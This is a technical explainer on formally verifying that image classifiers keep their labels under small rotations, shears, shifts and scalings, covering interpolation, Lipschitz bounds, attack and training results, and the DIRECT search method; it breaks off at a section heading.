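# Verifying the robustness of large image classifiers to rotations, shears and other geometric transformations

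## What is being verified when an image is rotated or sheared?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. It is geometrically robust if it still returns the right label when the picture is rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted a little. Verifying this means showing that it holds for every transformation within a stated range, not only for the ones that were tested.

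Many networks lack this property. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which a slight rotation fooled a network. Small rotations and shifts are also common wherever a camera moves. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), who work at Airbus and the French Aerospace Lab ONERA, want to verify networks that detect the runway while an aircraft lands. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) applies its method to a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a view of the road.

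### Scores, margin and parameter box

For each image, the network computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores a photograph of a cat 4.1 for "cat", 2.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.3. Rotating the photograph by six degrees might change the two scores to 3.2 and 3.4. The margin would then be −0.2, and the network would return "dog".

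Write $x$ for the original picture, $c$ for its correct class, $f_i$ for the score of class $i$, and $g_x(\kappa)$ for the picture after a transformation with parameter $\kappa$. The parameter may be a single number, such as an angle, or several numbers together. The margin is a function of it:

$$M(\kappa) = f_c(g_x(\kappa)) - \max_{i \neq c} f_i(g_x(\kappa))$$

The parameter box $B$ is the set of allowed parameter values, for example all angles from −10 to 10 degrees. With an angle and a shear factor together, the box is a rectangle. The property to be shown is

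$$M(\kappa) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \kappa \in B.$$

Wang and colleagues instead require the infimum of the margin over the box, its greatest lower bound, to be positive. The two conditions are equivalent when the box includes its edges and the margin varies continuously, because the margin then reaches its lowest value at some parameter in the box. Either way, the task is to minimise the margin over the box. If the minimum is above zero, no allowed transformation changes the answer.

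Testing individual angles cannot prove that a classifier is robust to rotation, however many are tested, because infinitely many untested angles lie between any two tested ones. When the angle varies continuously, the transformed images form an uncountable set. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this problem with a discrete version, in which the transformations produce only finitely many images and a computer can check them all.

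The property is also specific to each image. A proof for one photograph of a cat does not apply to another, so results in this field are reported as percentages of a test set.

### How a program computes the transformed picture

To transform an image, a program usually works backwards from the output. For each output pixel, it applies the inverse transformation to find the corresponding place in the original image and takes the value there. If it instead moved each original pixel forward to its new place, most pixels would land between grid positions, and some positions in the output would receive no value.

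Yang and colleagues measure positions from the centre of the image. They convert column $j$ of an image $W$ pixels wide, numbering columns from zero, to the coordinate $j - (W-1)/2$, and do the same for rows, with the vertical axis pointing up. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 collection of small colour photographs, the pixel centres lie at −15.5, −14.5 and so on up to 15.5. The outer edge of the image is 16 pixels from the centre.

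Cohen and colleagues list the inverse formulas:

| Transformation | Parameter | Place in the original for the output position $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle $\theta$ | $(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$ |
| Translation | shifts $v_1, v_2$ | $(x - v_1,\; y - v_2)$ |
| Scaling | factor $\lambda$ | $(x/\lambda,\; y/\lambda)$ |
| Shear | factor $m$ | $(x - m y,\; y)$ |

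A shear slides each row sideways in proportion to its distance above or below the centre, so an upright rectangle becomes a parallelogram. To combine transformations, a program applies their formulas one after another. Yang and colleagues describe scaling, then rotating, then shearing, with a parameter made up of three numbers, one for each step. Wang and colleagues print a combined matrix in which the scaling factor multiplies the cosines but not the sines. This matrix works for rotation or scaling alone, but it does not represent a rotation combined with uniform scaling, and it may be a misprint. Several of these works also allow changes in contrast and brightness, which alter pixel values but not positions.

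The place that the inverse formula returns rarely coincides with a pixel centre. Bilinear interpolation fills the gap with a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If $p_{a,b}$ is the value of the original pixel centred at $(a, b)$, the value at an arbitrary place $(u, v)$ is

$$I(u,v) = \sum_{a,b} p_{a,b}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-a|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-b|).$$

The sum runs over all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 image, but any pixel at least one unit away horizontally or vertically has zero weight, so at most four terms are nonzero. Balunović and colleagues write the formula with an extra factor of one quarter because they place their pixel centres two units apart.

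Take a rotation by 10 degrees and the output pixel at (10.5, 4.5). With cos 10° ≈ 0.985 and sin 10° ≈ 0.174, the inverse formula leads to the place (11.12, 2.61) in the original. The four nearest pixel centres there have the horizontal coordinates 10.5 and 11.5 and the vertical coordinates 2.5 and 3.5. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the values below are invented:

| Original pixel | Weight | Value | Product |
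|---|---|---|---|
| (10.5, 2.5) | 0.337 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| (11.5, 2.5) | 0.555 | 0.8 | 0.444 |
| (10.5, 3.5) | 0.041 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| (11.5, 3.5) | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.067 |

The weights add up to 1, and the output pixel receives the value 0.59.

Near the corners, the inverse formula can give a position outside the picture. Under the same rotation, the top right output pixel, at (15.5, 15.5), should take its value from (17.96, 12.57), where the original has no pixels. Yang and colleagues by default fill such positions with zeros, which leaves black wedges in the corners. The verified property therefore covers rotations of a stored picture, including the interpolation blur and black wedges, but not the somewhat different image that a camera records when it tilts by 10 degrees.

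A shear is the simplest case for seeing how one pixel's value changes with the parameter. The output pixel at (3.5, 15.5), in the top row, has its source at (3.5 − 15.5$m$, 15.5), so for a small positive $m$ its value depends only on the pixel at 3.5 and its left neighbour at 2.5. If their values are 0.2 and 0.9, a shear of 0.02 puts the source at 3.19 and gives 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.9 ≈ 0.42. As $m$ grows, the value rises along a straight line until $m$ reaches about 0.065. The source then passes the centre of the left neighbour and the value starts to depend on a different pair of pixels, which puts a kink in the line. Rotation also produces kinks, but the pieces between them are curved, because the source coordinates involve sines and cosines and the formula multiplies two weights that both change with the angle. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness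 of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, name this combination of curvature and kinks as one reason verification is difficult. The network then adds its own nonlinearity.

### How far the pixels move

Ranges such as "shear 2" or "rotation 10" are easier to picture in pixels. A shear with factor $m$ moves a row at height $y$ by $|m y|$ pixels, so a factor of 0.02 moves the edge of a 32 by 32 image, 16 pixels from the centre, by 0.32 pixel. A rotation by $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, so 10 degrees moves the corner of the same image, 22.6 pixels from the centre, by about 3.9 pixels. The next table gives the largest displacement of any point in 32 by 32 images, the CIFAR-10 format, and in 64 by 64 images, the format of a larger collection named Tiny ImageNet.

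| Transformation | 32 by 32 image | 64 by 64 image |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by 2 pixels | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shear with factor 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Enlargement by 2 percent | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 1.97 | 3.95 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 3.94 | 7.89 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 11.71 | 23.43 |

Except for translation, these transformations move pixels farther in larger images, so the same range can disturb a larger image much more. The road scenes that Yang and colleagues used measure 66 by 200 pixels. Rotating one by 2 degrees moves its corners 3.7 pixels, nearly as far as a 10-degree rotation moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

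In the three papers compared here, "shear 2" means a shearing factor of 2 percent, or 0.02, which barely slants an image, whereas a factor of 2 would severely distort it. Balunović and colleagues define Sh(m) as a shearing factor between plus and minus m percent, and Yang and colleagues use the same convention. Cohen and colleagues give a shear interval of size 2 in their main results but list it as 0.020 in the settings for the same experiment, so they also mean 2 percent.

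Batten and colleagues are less consistent in how they state the size of a transformation. They describe one test as a shear of 2 percent, but elsewhere use labels such as Sh(0.2) and Sc(1.1), which seem to be plain factors, meaning a 20 percent shear and a 10 percent enlargement. Their results support this reading, because under Sh(0.2) they found counterexamples for roughly three quarters of the handwritten digits they gave to a small network. If the label meant 0.2 percent, the outermost row of a digit would have moved by only about 0.03 pixel, which would be very unlikely to cause so many failures.

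### Proofs, certificates and estimates

A verification method is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it also recognises every robust input. A sound method's positive answers can therefore be trusted, and completeness limits how often the method ends without an answer.

Most practical methods for geometric transformations are incomplete. Batten and colleagues explain that the true minimum of the margin is hard to compute, so a verifier computes a lower bound on it instead. A positive lower bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Batten and colleagues use a complete checker for the network itself, but the whole procedure is still incomplete because the checker works on an enclosure. This is a set, described by bounds on each pixel, that contains every transformed image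 and, unavoidably, some images that no rotation or shear would produce. If the network misclassifies one of these extra images, the proof fails even though the image is not a counterexample.

One way to obtain a lower bound is through a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, then for any two parameter values

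$$|M(\kappa) - M(\kappa')| \le L\,|\kappa - \kappa'|.$$

Suppose the margin is 0.5 for the unrotated picture and $L$ is 0.04 per degree. The margin can fall by at most 0.4 within 10 degrees, so a single run of the network is enough to prove that it stays at or above 0.1 for all angles from −10 to 10. If $L$ is 0.06, the lower bound is −0.1, which doesn't show whether the margin stays positive. When there are several parameters, each can have its own constant, and the bounds on the changes they cause are added together.

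A proof needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues prove that the rate at which a bilinearly interpolated image changes with each transformation parameter has a finite limit, but the bound must also account for the network. They note that computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Measuring slopes at sampled points gives only a lower bound. For example, Balunović and colleagues give the value of one pixel of a rotated digit at five angles, including 0.79 at 0.5 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians. The pixel's value changes by an average of 1.75 per radian between these two angles, so any valid Lipschitz constant for it is at least 1.75, but the value may change faster somewhere in between, which would require a larger constant.

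The literature accordingly contains three kinds of result, and their strength differs a good deal:

- A deterministic proof is a sound demonstration, with no chance of sampling error, that the margin stays positive over the whole parameter box.
- A probabilistic certificate is a guarantee that holds except with a small stated probability, because it rests on random samples.
- An estimated lower bound is a lower bound on the margin computed from a guessed Lipschitz constant, or from a guessed Hölder constant, which limits change by a power of the distance; if the guess is too low the bound can be wrong, so it is not a proof.

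Authors disagree about what counts as "sound" or "verified". Yang and colleagues call the probabilistic methods unsound because they can label a region robust even though it contains a misclassified image. This is correct in the strict sense, but a certificate with a stated error probability is still much more informative than an estimate whose chance of error nobody has calculated. Wang and colleagues call robustness "verified" when their lower bound is positive, but they only estimate that bound, using the largest slope among sampled points. Cohen and colleagues do not count smoothing (the random-sampling approach) or the recent work with Hölder constants as deterministic and sound.

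### Reading the percentages

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. The kind of certificate has to be stated. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the worst transformation found by a search. If the certificates are deterministic proofs, the true share of robust images is at least the certified accuracy, because every certified image is robust, and at most the attack accuracy, because the search has shown that the remaining images are not robust.

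Published tables do not always use these definitions. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues report 87.8 percent of images certified by deterministic proof, while Yang and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both give 65 percent for the same method and rotation range. The two figures differ only in their denominators. Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images and discarded those that the network misclassified before any rotation. Cohen and colleagues reran the method and kept all 100. The network classified 74 of these correctly, and 65 out of 74 is 87.8 percent.

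The "Attacked" column in the 2019 paper gives 10.8 percent for the same test. This is the success rate of an attack that tried 100 random transformations per image, and it corresponds to 8 of the 74 correctly classified images. Together, the two papers imply that 26 of the 100 images were misclassified from the start, 8 were misclassified after a rotation, 65 were proved robust, and 1 was neither broken by the attack nor proved robust. Certified accuracy is therefore 65 percent, and accuracy under attack is 66 percent. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of large classifiers, the "Attack" column gives the accuracy that remains under attack, not the attack's success rate, so a higher number is better for the network.

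## Why does robustness to pixel noise say little about rotations?

Research on fooling image classifiers has mostly dealt with pixel noise, where an attacker may change each pixel value independently by up to a fixed amount. A common limit for colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a viewer hardly notices. The noise ball around a picture is the set of all images within that limit. A network is robust to noise of this size if it returns the right label for every image in the ball. Verification research has concentrated on this property, but a proof for the ball covers almost none of the picture's small rotations.

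### An edge that moves by one pixel

If a 32 by 32 greyscale image is black on its left half and white on its right half, shifting it one pixel to the right turns the 32 pixels just right of the boundary from white to black and leaves the other 992 unchanged. The picture looks the same to a viewer, but each of those 32 pixels has changed by 1.0, about 32 times the noise limit.

The shift changes the image by about the same total amount as full-strength noise. The noise changes all 1,024 pixels by 0.031 each, for a total of 32.1, while the shift changes only 32 pixels along the edge by 1.0 each, for a total of 32. Cohen and colleagues note that noise alters intensities at fixed positions, while a geometric transformation moves pixel values and interpolates between them.

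Under bilinear interpolation, a shift by a fraction $s$ of a pixel changes the column by $s$, so the usual noise ball of radius 8/255 contains shifts of this image up to 0.031 pixel. A rotation about the centre moves the edge farthest in the top and bottom rows, where the change reaches 8/255 at an angle of about 0.12 degree. Most edges in photographs are softer, so the ball contains somewhat larger movements, but a photograph with even one sharp outline has the same small limit.

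Widening the ball doesn't help. It needs a radius of 1.0 to contain the image shifted by one pixel. If the image has only black and white pixels, a ball of that radius contains every greyscale image of the same size. The network would be robust over this ball only if it gave all of them the same label, which no useful classifier does.

A much tighter enclosure gives each pixel its own interval. For shifts between 0 and 1 pixel, the 32 pixels beside the edge can then take any value from 0 to 1, and all the others stay fixed. At any given shift, those 32 pixels all have the same value, but the intervals let them vary separately, so the enclosure also contains a column of alternating black and white pixels. No shift produces that image, but the proof fails if the network mislabels it.

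In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against camera movements and make the same objection to noise balls: a large enough ball may contain the transformed images, but it ignores the constraints that define the transformation, and the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. Tying each pixel's limits to the angle or shift removes much of this looseness.

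### Few parameters, and a loss that misleads gradients

The search spaces also differ in size. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If an attacker considered only two options for each, the number of candidate images would have more than 45,000 digits. A geometric transformation has one to four parameters, so a program can try a few hundred combinations.

To find harmful pixel noise, attackers rely on gradients. They compute how each pixel value affects the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct class. Then they change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeat. The same method works in principle for the angle and two shifts that define a rotation and translation, because bilinear interpolation lets a program compute how these three numbers affect the loss.

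Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found the opposite. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to roughly 10 percent of the image size. The limit on shifts was 3 pixels for two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for a third, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They used three attacks. The first was a gradient attack that took 200 steps from a random start. The second, worst-of-10, drew ten random transformations and kept the most damaging one. The third tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks with standard training still classified correctly.

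| Images | No transformation | One random transformation | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Trying ten random transformations lowered it far more and required no access to the network's internals.

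Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and a sideways shift for a few random images. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak, so it often stops at a low one. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. Earlier experiments with pixel noise had found that different starting points lead to peaks of similar height, so it hardly matters which one an attack climbs. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters in a rotation and shift makes the problem worse. This seems plausible, since an attack that can adjust only three numbers has few directions in which to escape a low peak.

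The angles that fool a network are scattered as well. For many ImageNet photographs they formed several separate intervals with correct answers in between.

Even the grid search can miss some of these intervals, because it only tests points 2 degrees apart in angle and 1.5 pixels apart in shift on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the shifts are 12 pixels apart, which leaves large gaps where the search could miss failures.

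### Training against noise and training against rotations

Engstrom and colleagues then compared training methods. Noise-based adversarial training trains the network on images to which an attack has added the most harmful noise it could find within the limit. Random augmentation rotates and shifts each training image at random, within the attacker's range. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of each training image, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the one with the highest loss. With $k$ draws, the method is called worst-of-$k$. The second figure in each cell is again accuracy under the grid search.

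| Training | MNIST, original / grid | CIFAR-10, original / grid | ImageNet, original / grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3 / 26.0 | 92.6 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| Noise-based adversarial | 98.7 / 1.2 | 80.2 / 6.0 | – |
| Random augmentation | 99.5 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 58.9 | 66.0 / 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.5 / 97.3 | 91.3 / 69.2 | 76.1 / 52.8 |

Training against pixel noise gave practically no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the network much worse because accuracy under shifts alone fell from 89.8 to 34.1 percent, while accuracy under rotations alone barely changed. On CIFAR-10 accuracy under rotations and shifts combined rose by three percentage points, but accuracy under rotations alone fell from 24.7 to 21.0 percent. The comparison did not include a noise-trained ImageNet network, though researchers later tested large classifiers including an adversarially trained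 Inception v3. When Engstrom and colleagues added pixel noise to a rotated and shifted image, the two losses of accuracy roughly added up, as one would expect if the weaknesses were unrelated.

Random augmentation worked well on the small images but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on untransformed photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under the grid search by more than 20 points without that loss, but made training about six times as slow. Engstrom and colleagues guess that a better search for the worst transformation during training would help further, but the computation grows quickly with more draws, and gradients are no substitute (see the first table).

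The best results came from combining this training with a vote, in which the network classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. Accuracy under the grid search reached 98 percent on MNIST, 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet. But the vote lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on untransformed images from 92.6 to 80.4 percent.

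All of these are accuracies under attack. According to *Training or Architecture?* (2021), training on transformed images, even the worst ones a search can find, never yields provable invariance.

### Is the missing border to blame?

Rotations and shifts also push part of the picture out of the frame, so the failures might have come from lost content. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by training networks on images with a black margin wide enough that nothing left the frame. Accuracy under the grid search rose only from 2.8 to 6.6 percent for the standard CIFAR-10 network and fell from 31.4 to 15.4 percent for the ImageNet network, so lost content doesn't explain the failures.

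Random cropping, a standard part of training on photographs, had given the networks some protection. Without it, accuracy under the grid search fell to 1.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 16.5 percent on ImageNet.

Robustness to rotations also depends on how the empty areas of the image are filled. Another CIFAR-10 test filled them with either black pixels or a mirror image of the picture's edge. A network trained on randomly transformed images with black fill scored 59.9 percent under the grid search with black fill and 40.6 percent with mirrored fill. Training with mirrored fill reversed the pattern (41.5 and 54.0 percent), and training with a random mixture of both gave 57.0 and 52.6 percent. These figures can be compared only with one another, because the standard network scores 8.1 percent in this test but 2.8 percent in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Still, a difference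 of almost 20 points is large for something that a verifier might treat as a technical detail, and a proof for rotations with black corners does not carry over to rotations with mirrored ones.

### Does one kind of robustness cost the other?

The MNIST result, where noise training cut accuracy under the grid search from 26 to 1 percent, suggests that the two kinds of robustness may conflict. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that they do in an artificial task in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Each input is a grid of numbers with the label +1 or −1. One strong pixel shows the label with moderate random error. The other pixels are each so weakly correlated with the label that they are informative only when added together.

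An invented example shows how robustness to pixel noise can conflict with robustness to shifts. Suppose an image has 10,000 weak pixels, each with a mean of +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 1, and one strong pixel with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that adds up the weak pixels is right 97.7 percent of the time, and so is one that reads only the strong pixel. Noise of 0.04 per pixel reverses the sign of every weak pixel's mean, which reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 2.3 percent but the second's only to 97.3 percent. A small shift instead harms the second classifier, because the strong pixel moves and the classifier reads a weak pixel in its old position, which is barely better than chance. The first classifier can ignore the few positions where the strong pixel might land and use the rest.

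Tramèr and Boneh show that no cleverer classifier escapes. If the attacker can move the strong pixel to $N$ places, the average of the two error rates is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N}),$$

where 1/2 is the error rate of guessing. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 49$.

Robustness to noise and robustness to rotations conflicted less on real images than on the simple distributions Tramèr and Boneh analyzed, which they warn may not be evidence about practice. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against both noise and rotation-plus-shift attacks usually had 5 to 10 percent more errors than networks trained against only one of them. Tramèr and Boneh also found that an attacker who combines a weaker rotation with weaker noise can cause more errors than one who must choose between them at full strength, so testing the two separately can underestimate a network's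 vulnerability.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations instead of worst-case ones, over the full range up to 180 degrees. They too prove a trade-off in an artificial task. One of the pixels is immune to both noise and rotation and shows the right label with probability $p$. If a classifier is right on a share $s$ of randomly rotated inputs, its accuracy under noise is at most

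$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,s.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $s = 0.95$ the limit is 37 percent, which is a severe conflict. For $p = 0.95$ and the same $s$ it is 95 percent, and a classifier that uses only the immune pixel reaches 95 percent on both measures. The theorem therefore rules out high scores on both only when the immune pixel is unreliable. The proof in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* also relies on an older inequality that limits accuracy on unrotated inputs in the same way, so the theorem is weak evidence that robustness to rotations in particular must be low.

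The experiments carry more weight. On CIFAR-10, MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues found that networks became more sensitive to noise as they trained on wider rotations, and that their labels became less stable under rotation as they trained against stronger noise. The first effect also appeared in rotation-equivariant networks, whose internal features turn along with the picture. For one network on CIFAR-10 the percentages of correct answers were:

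| Training | Original images | Random rotations up to 180 degrees | Noise attack, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Noise attacks | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Both at once | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Both, in growing doses | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |

Noise training alone lowered accuracy by less than one point on rotated images here, but by 13 points on the originals. The two goals conflict more clearly when a single network has to learn both. Its accuracy is 12 points lower under noise and 30 points lower under rotation than that of the specialised networks. Training for one goal after the other did not help, because the second round erased the gains from the first.

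Part of the loss comes from the training schedule. For the last row, Kamath and colleagues widened the rotations from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and raised the noise limit from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255 during training. This raised accuracy by 3 points under noise, almost 8 under rotation, and 10 on the original images.

A later paper, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), reports that building rotation- and scale-equivariant layers into networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 improved accuracy under noise attacks, without adversarial training. This need not contradict Kamath and colleagues, whose equivariant networks lost noise robustness as the range of rotations in training widened. The theory in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* is less persuasive. Its main theorem implies that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to noise on an image and on its rotated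 copies, but not that this sensitivity is small. The "certified" bounds rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant, so they are not proven.

Equivariance has a more direct effect on geometric attacks. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found rotation-equivariant networks significantly less vulnerable to these attacks than regular networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns the vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and tests it on shifts. Under the worst of 169 shifts, in whole-pixel or half-pixel steps, the smallest version lost 2 percent of its accuracy in relative terms and a larger one lost less than 1 percent. The shifts were cyclic, with pixels that leave on one side re-entering on the other, so the test avoids the border problem.

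Such gains do not necessarily extend from one geometric transformation to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tests networks that average each feature over the whole picture, so that its position no longer matters. This made them much more robust to shifts but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling. The networks that kept the spatial layout of their features were more stable under rotation.

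## How does dividing the parameter space find the worst transformation?

The worst transformation in a parameter box is the one with the lowest margin. A program can search for it without access to the network's internals. It transforms the picture with some parameter value, runs the network on the result and records the margin. Each run is a query, and search methods differ in how they choose the next query.

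The simplest methods are the random and grid searches that Engstrom and colleagues used as attacks. If the network fails on a share $q$ of the parameter box, then $k$ random draws all miss the failures with probability $(1-q)^k$. For example, if the angles run from −27 to 27 degrees and the network fails only between 23 and 24 degrees, $q$ is 1/54. In that case, 100 draws miss the failures about 15 percent of the time, and 1,000 draws almost never do.

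A grid with one query per degree is certain to hit that interval, but it can miss a narrower one. A Lipschitz constant $L$ for the margin removes this doubt. If neighbouring queries are $h$ degrees apart and every angle lies within $h/2$ of a query, then

$$\min_{\kappa \in B} M(\kappa) \;\ge\; \min_{\text{grid}} M - \frac{L\,h}{2}.$$

With $L$ = 0.25 per degree and a lowest recorded margin of 0.5, any spacing under 4 degrees is enough for a proof. Most of the queries are unnecessary, however, because a single query rules out failures for almost 16 degrees on either side where the margin is 4, compared with only 2 degrees where it is 0.5. A search can use the margins it has already found to concentrate its queries where the margin is small.

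### Searching with a known Lipschitz constant

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) trace this idea to two papers from 1972, one by Piyavskii and one by Shubert. Finkel (2003), in *DIRECT Optimization Algorithm User Guide*, explains Shubert's method for a single parameter. The program first queries both ends of the range, $a$ and $b$. The margin can fall no faster than $L$ from either end, so its graph lies above two straight lines, one descending from each end. The lines meet in a V, and the lowest point of the V has the position and height

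$$\kappa_1 = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{M(a)-M(b)}{2L}, \qquad v = \frac{M(a)+M(b)}{2} - \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}.$$

The height $v$ is a lower bound on the margin over the whole range. The program next queries $\kappa_1$, which divides the range into two intervals with a smaller V under each. It then continues with whichever interval has the lowest bound. Both new bounds equal the average of $v$ and the margin at $\kappa_1$, so each query halves the gap between the lower bound and the margin at the queried point.

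Take angles from −10 to 10 degrees and $L$ = 0.3 per degree, with invented margins:

| Angle queried | Margin found | Lower bound for the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| −10 and 10 | 2.0 and 1.0 | −1.50 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.15 |
| −2.8 | 1.6 | −0.15 |
| 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.375 |

The fourth query raises the bound only for the left interval, so the overall bound stays at −0.15 until the fifth query raises it for the right interval. The overall bound is then positive, so five runs of the network have proved robustness for the whole range, provided that 0.3 is a Lipschitz constant.

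That condition is the main difficulty. Finkel notes that the search may miss the minimum if the constant is too low, and is slow if the constant is too high. In the example, a constant of 0.6 would lower the first bound from −1.5 to −4.5. The method also does not extend naturally to several parameters, because it starts from the ends of an interval, and a box with $n$ parameters has $2^n$ corners.

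Some later methods estimate the constant by multiplying the steepest slope between queried points by a safety factor. Jones and Martins (2020) review these methods in *The DIRECT algorithm* and find them sensitive to the factor, since too high a value slows the search and too low a value may keep it from reaching the minimum.

### DIRECT: searching without the constant

Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman (1993), in *Lipschitzian optimization without the Lipschitz constant*, introduced a search that needs neither the corners nor the constant. Its name, DIRECT, is short for "dividing rectangles". Applied to the margin of a classifier, it works as follows:

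1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the parameter box becomes a unit cube.
2. Query the centre of the cube.
3. Split the cube into thirds and query the centres of the new boxes.
4. Select every box that could contain the minimum for some Lipschitz constant.
5. Split the selected boxes in the same way, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget of queries or rounds runs out.

Splitting a box into thirds saves queries because the centre of the box is also the centre of its middle third. The old query can be reused, so the split needs only two new ones. If DIRECT cut boxes in half, the old query would lie on the border between the halves.

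When there are several parameters, DIRECT sets the order of splitting by querying two points along each one and recording the lower result. The points lie on either side of the box's centre, a third of the side length away. DIRECT splits the whole box into thirds along the parameter with the lowest recorded result, then splits the middle third along the parameter with the next lowest, and so on. This leaves the most promising points in the largest boxes, which the selection rule favours. In later rounds, DIRECT splits a box only along its longest sides, so the box shrinks in every direction.

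Finkel demonstrates this on the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test problem with two variables between −2 and 2 and a minimum of 3. The first two queries along one variable return 3,542 and 201, and those along the other return 358 and 67,207. DIRECT splits along the first variable because 201 is lower than 358. Its best value is 3.65 after 37 queries and 3.07 after 61, but it takes 191 to come within 0.01 percent of the minimum. Jones and Martins note that DIRECT often gets near the minimum quickly and then refines its estimate slowly. The slow refinement matters less for finding misclassified images, since any margin at or below zero is enough to show a misclassification.

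### Which boxes could hold the minimum?

Let $c_j$ be the centre of box $j$ and $d_j$ the distance from the centre to its corners. If $K$ were a valid Lipschitz constant, the margin in the box could not fall below $M(c_j) - K d_j$. A search with a known constant would simply split the box with the lowest such bound. DIRECT instead selects box $j$ if there is at least one positive number $K$ for which both of these conditions hold:

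$$M(c_j) - K d_j \;\le\; M(c_i) - K d_i \quad \text{for every box } i,$$

$$M(c_j) - K d_j \;\le\; M_{\min} - \varepsilon\,|M_{\min}|.$$

Here $M_{\min}$ is the lowest margin found so far and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.0001. The second condition keeps DIRECT from querying tiny boxes where it could barely lower $M_{\min}$.

A small $K$ gives priority to boxes with a low margin at the centre, and a large $K$ to big boxes, which contain more unexplored space. Jones and Martins point out that a valid Lipschitz constant is usually large, so a search that relies on one mostly explores. DIRECT allows every $K$, so it explores big boxes and refines low-margin ones in the same round.

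Under this rule, a box can qualify only if no box of the same size has a lower margin. The largest box with the lowest margin always qualifies, because a large enough $K$ puts it ahead of all smaller ones. The largest boxes therefore keep shrinking, and the queries eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the parameter box. If the margin is continuous, DIRECT will thus get as close as desired to the true minimum after a finite, though possibly enormous, number of queries.

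Jones and Martins prove that no deterministic search can converge only to the minimum for every continuous function, although doing so would be more efficient. Suppose such a search never queried any point in some interval. The function could then be changed only inside that interval, by adding a sharp dip below the old minimum. The search would receive the same values as before, make the same queries and miss the dip.

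### A search worked by hand

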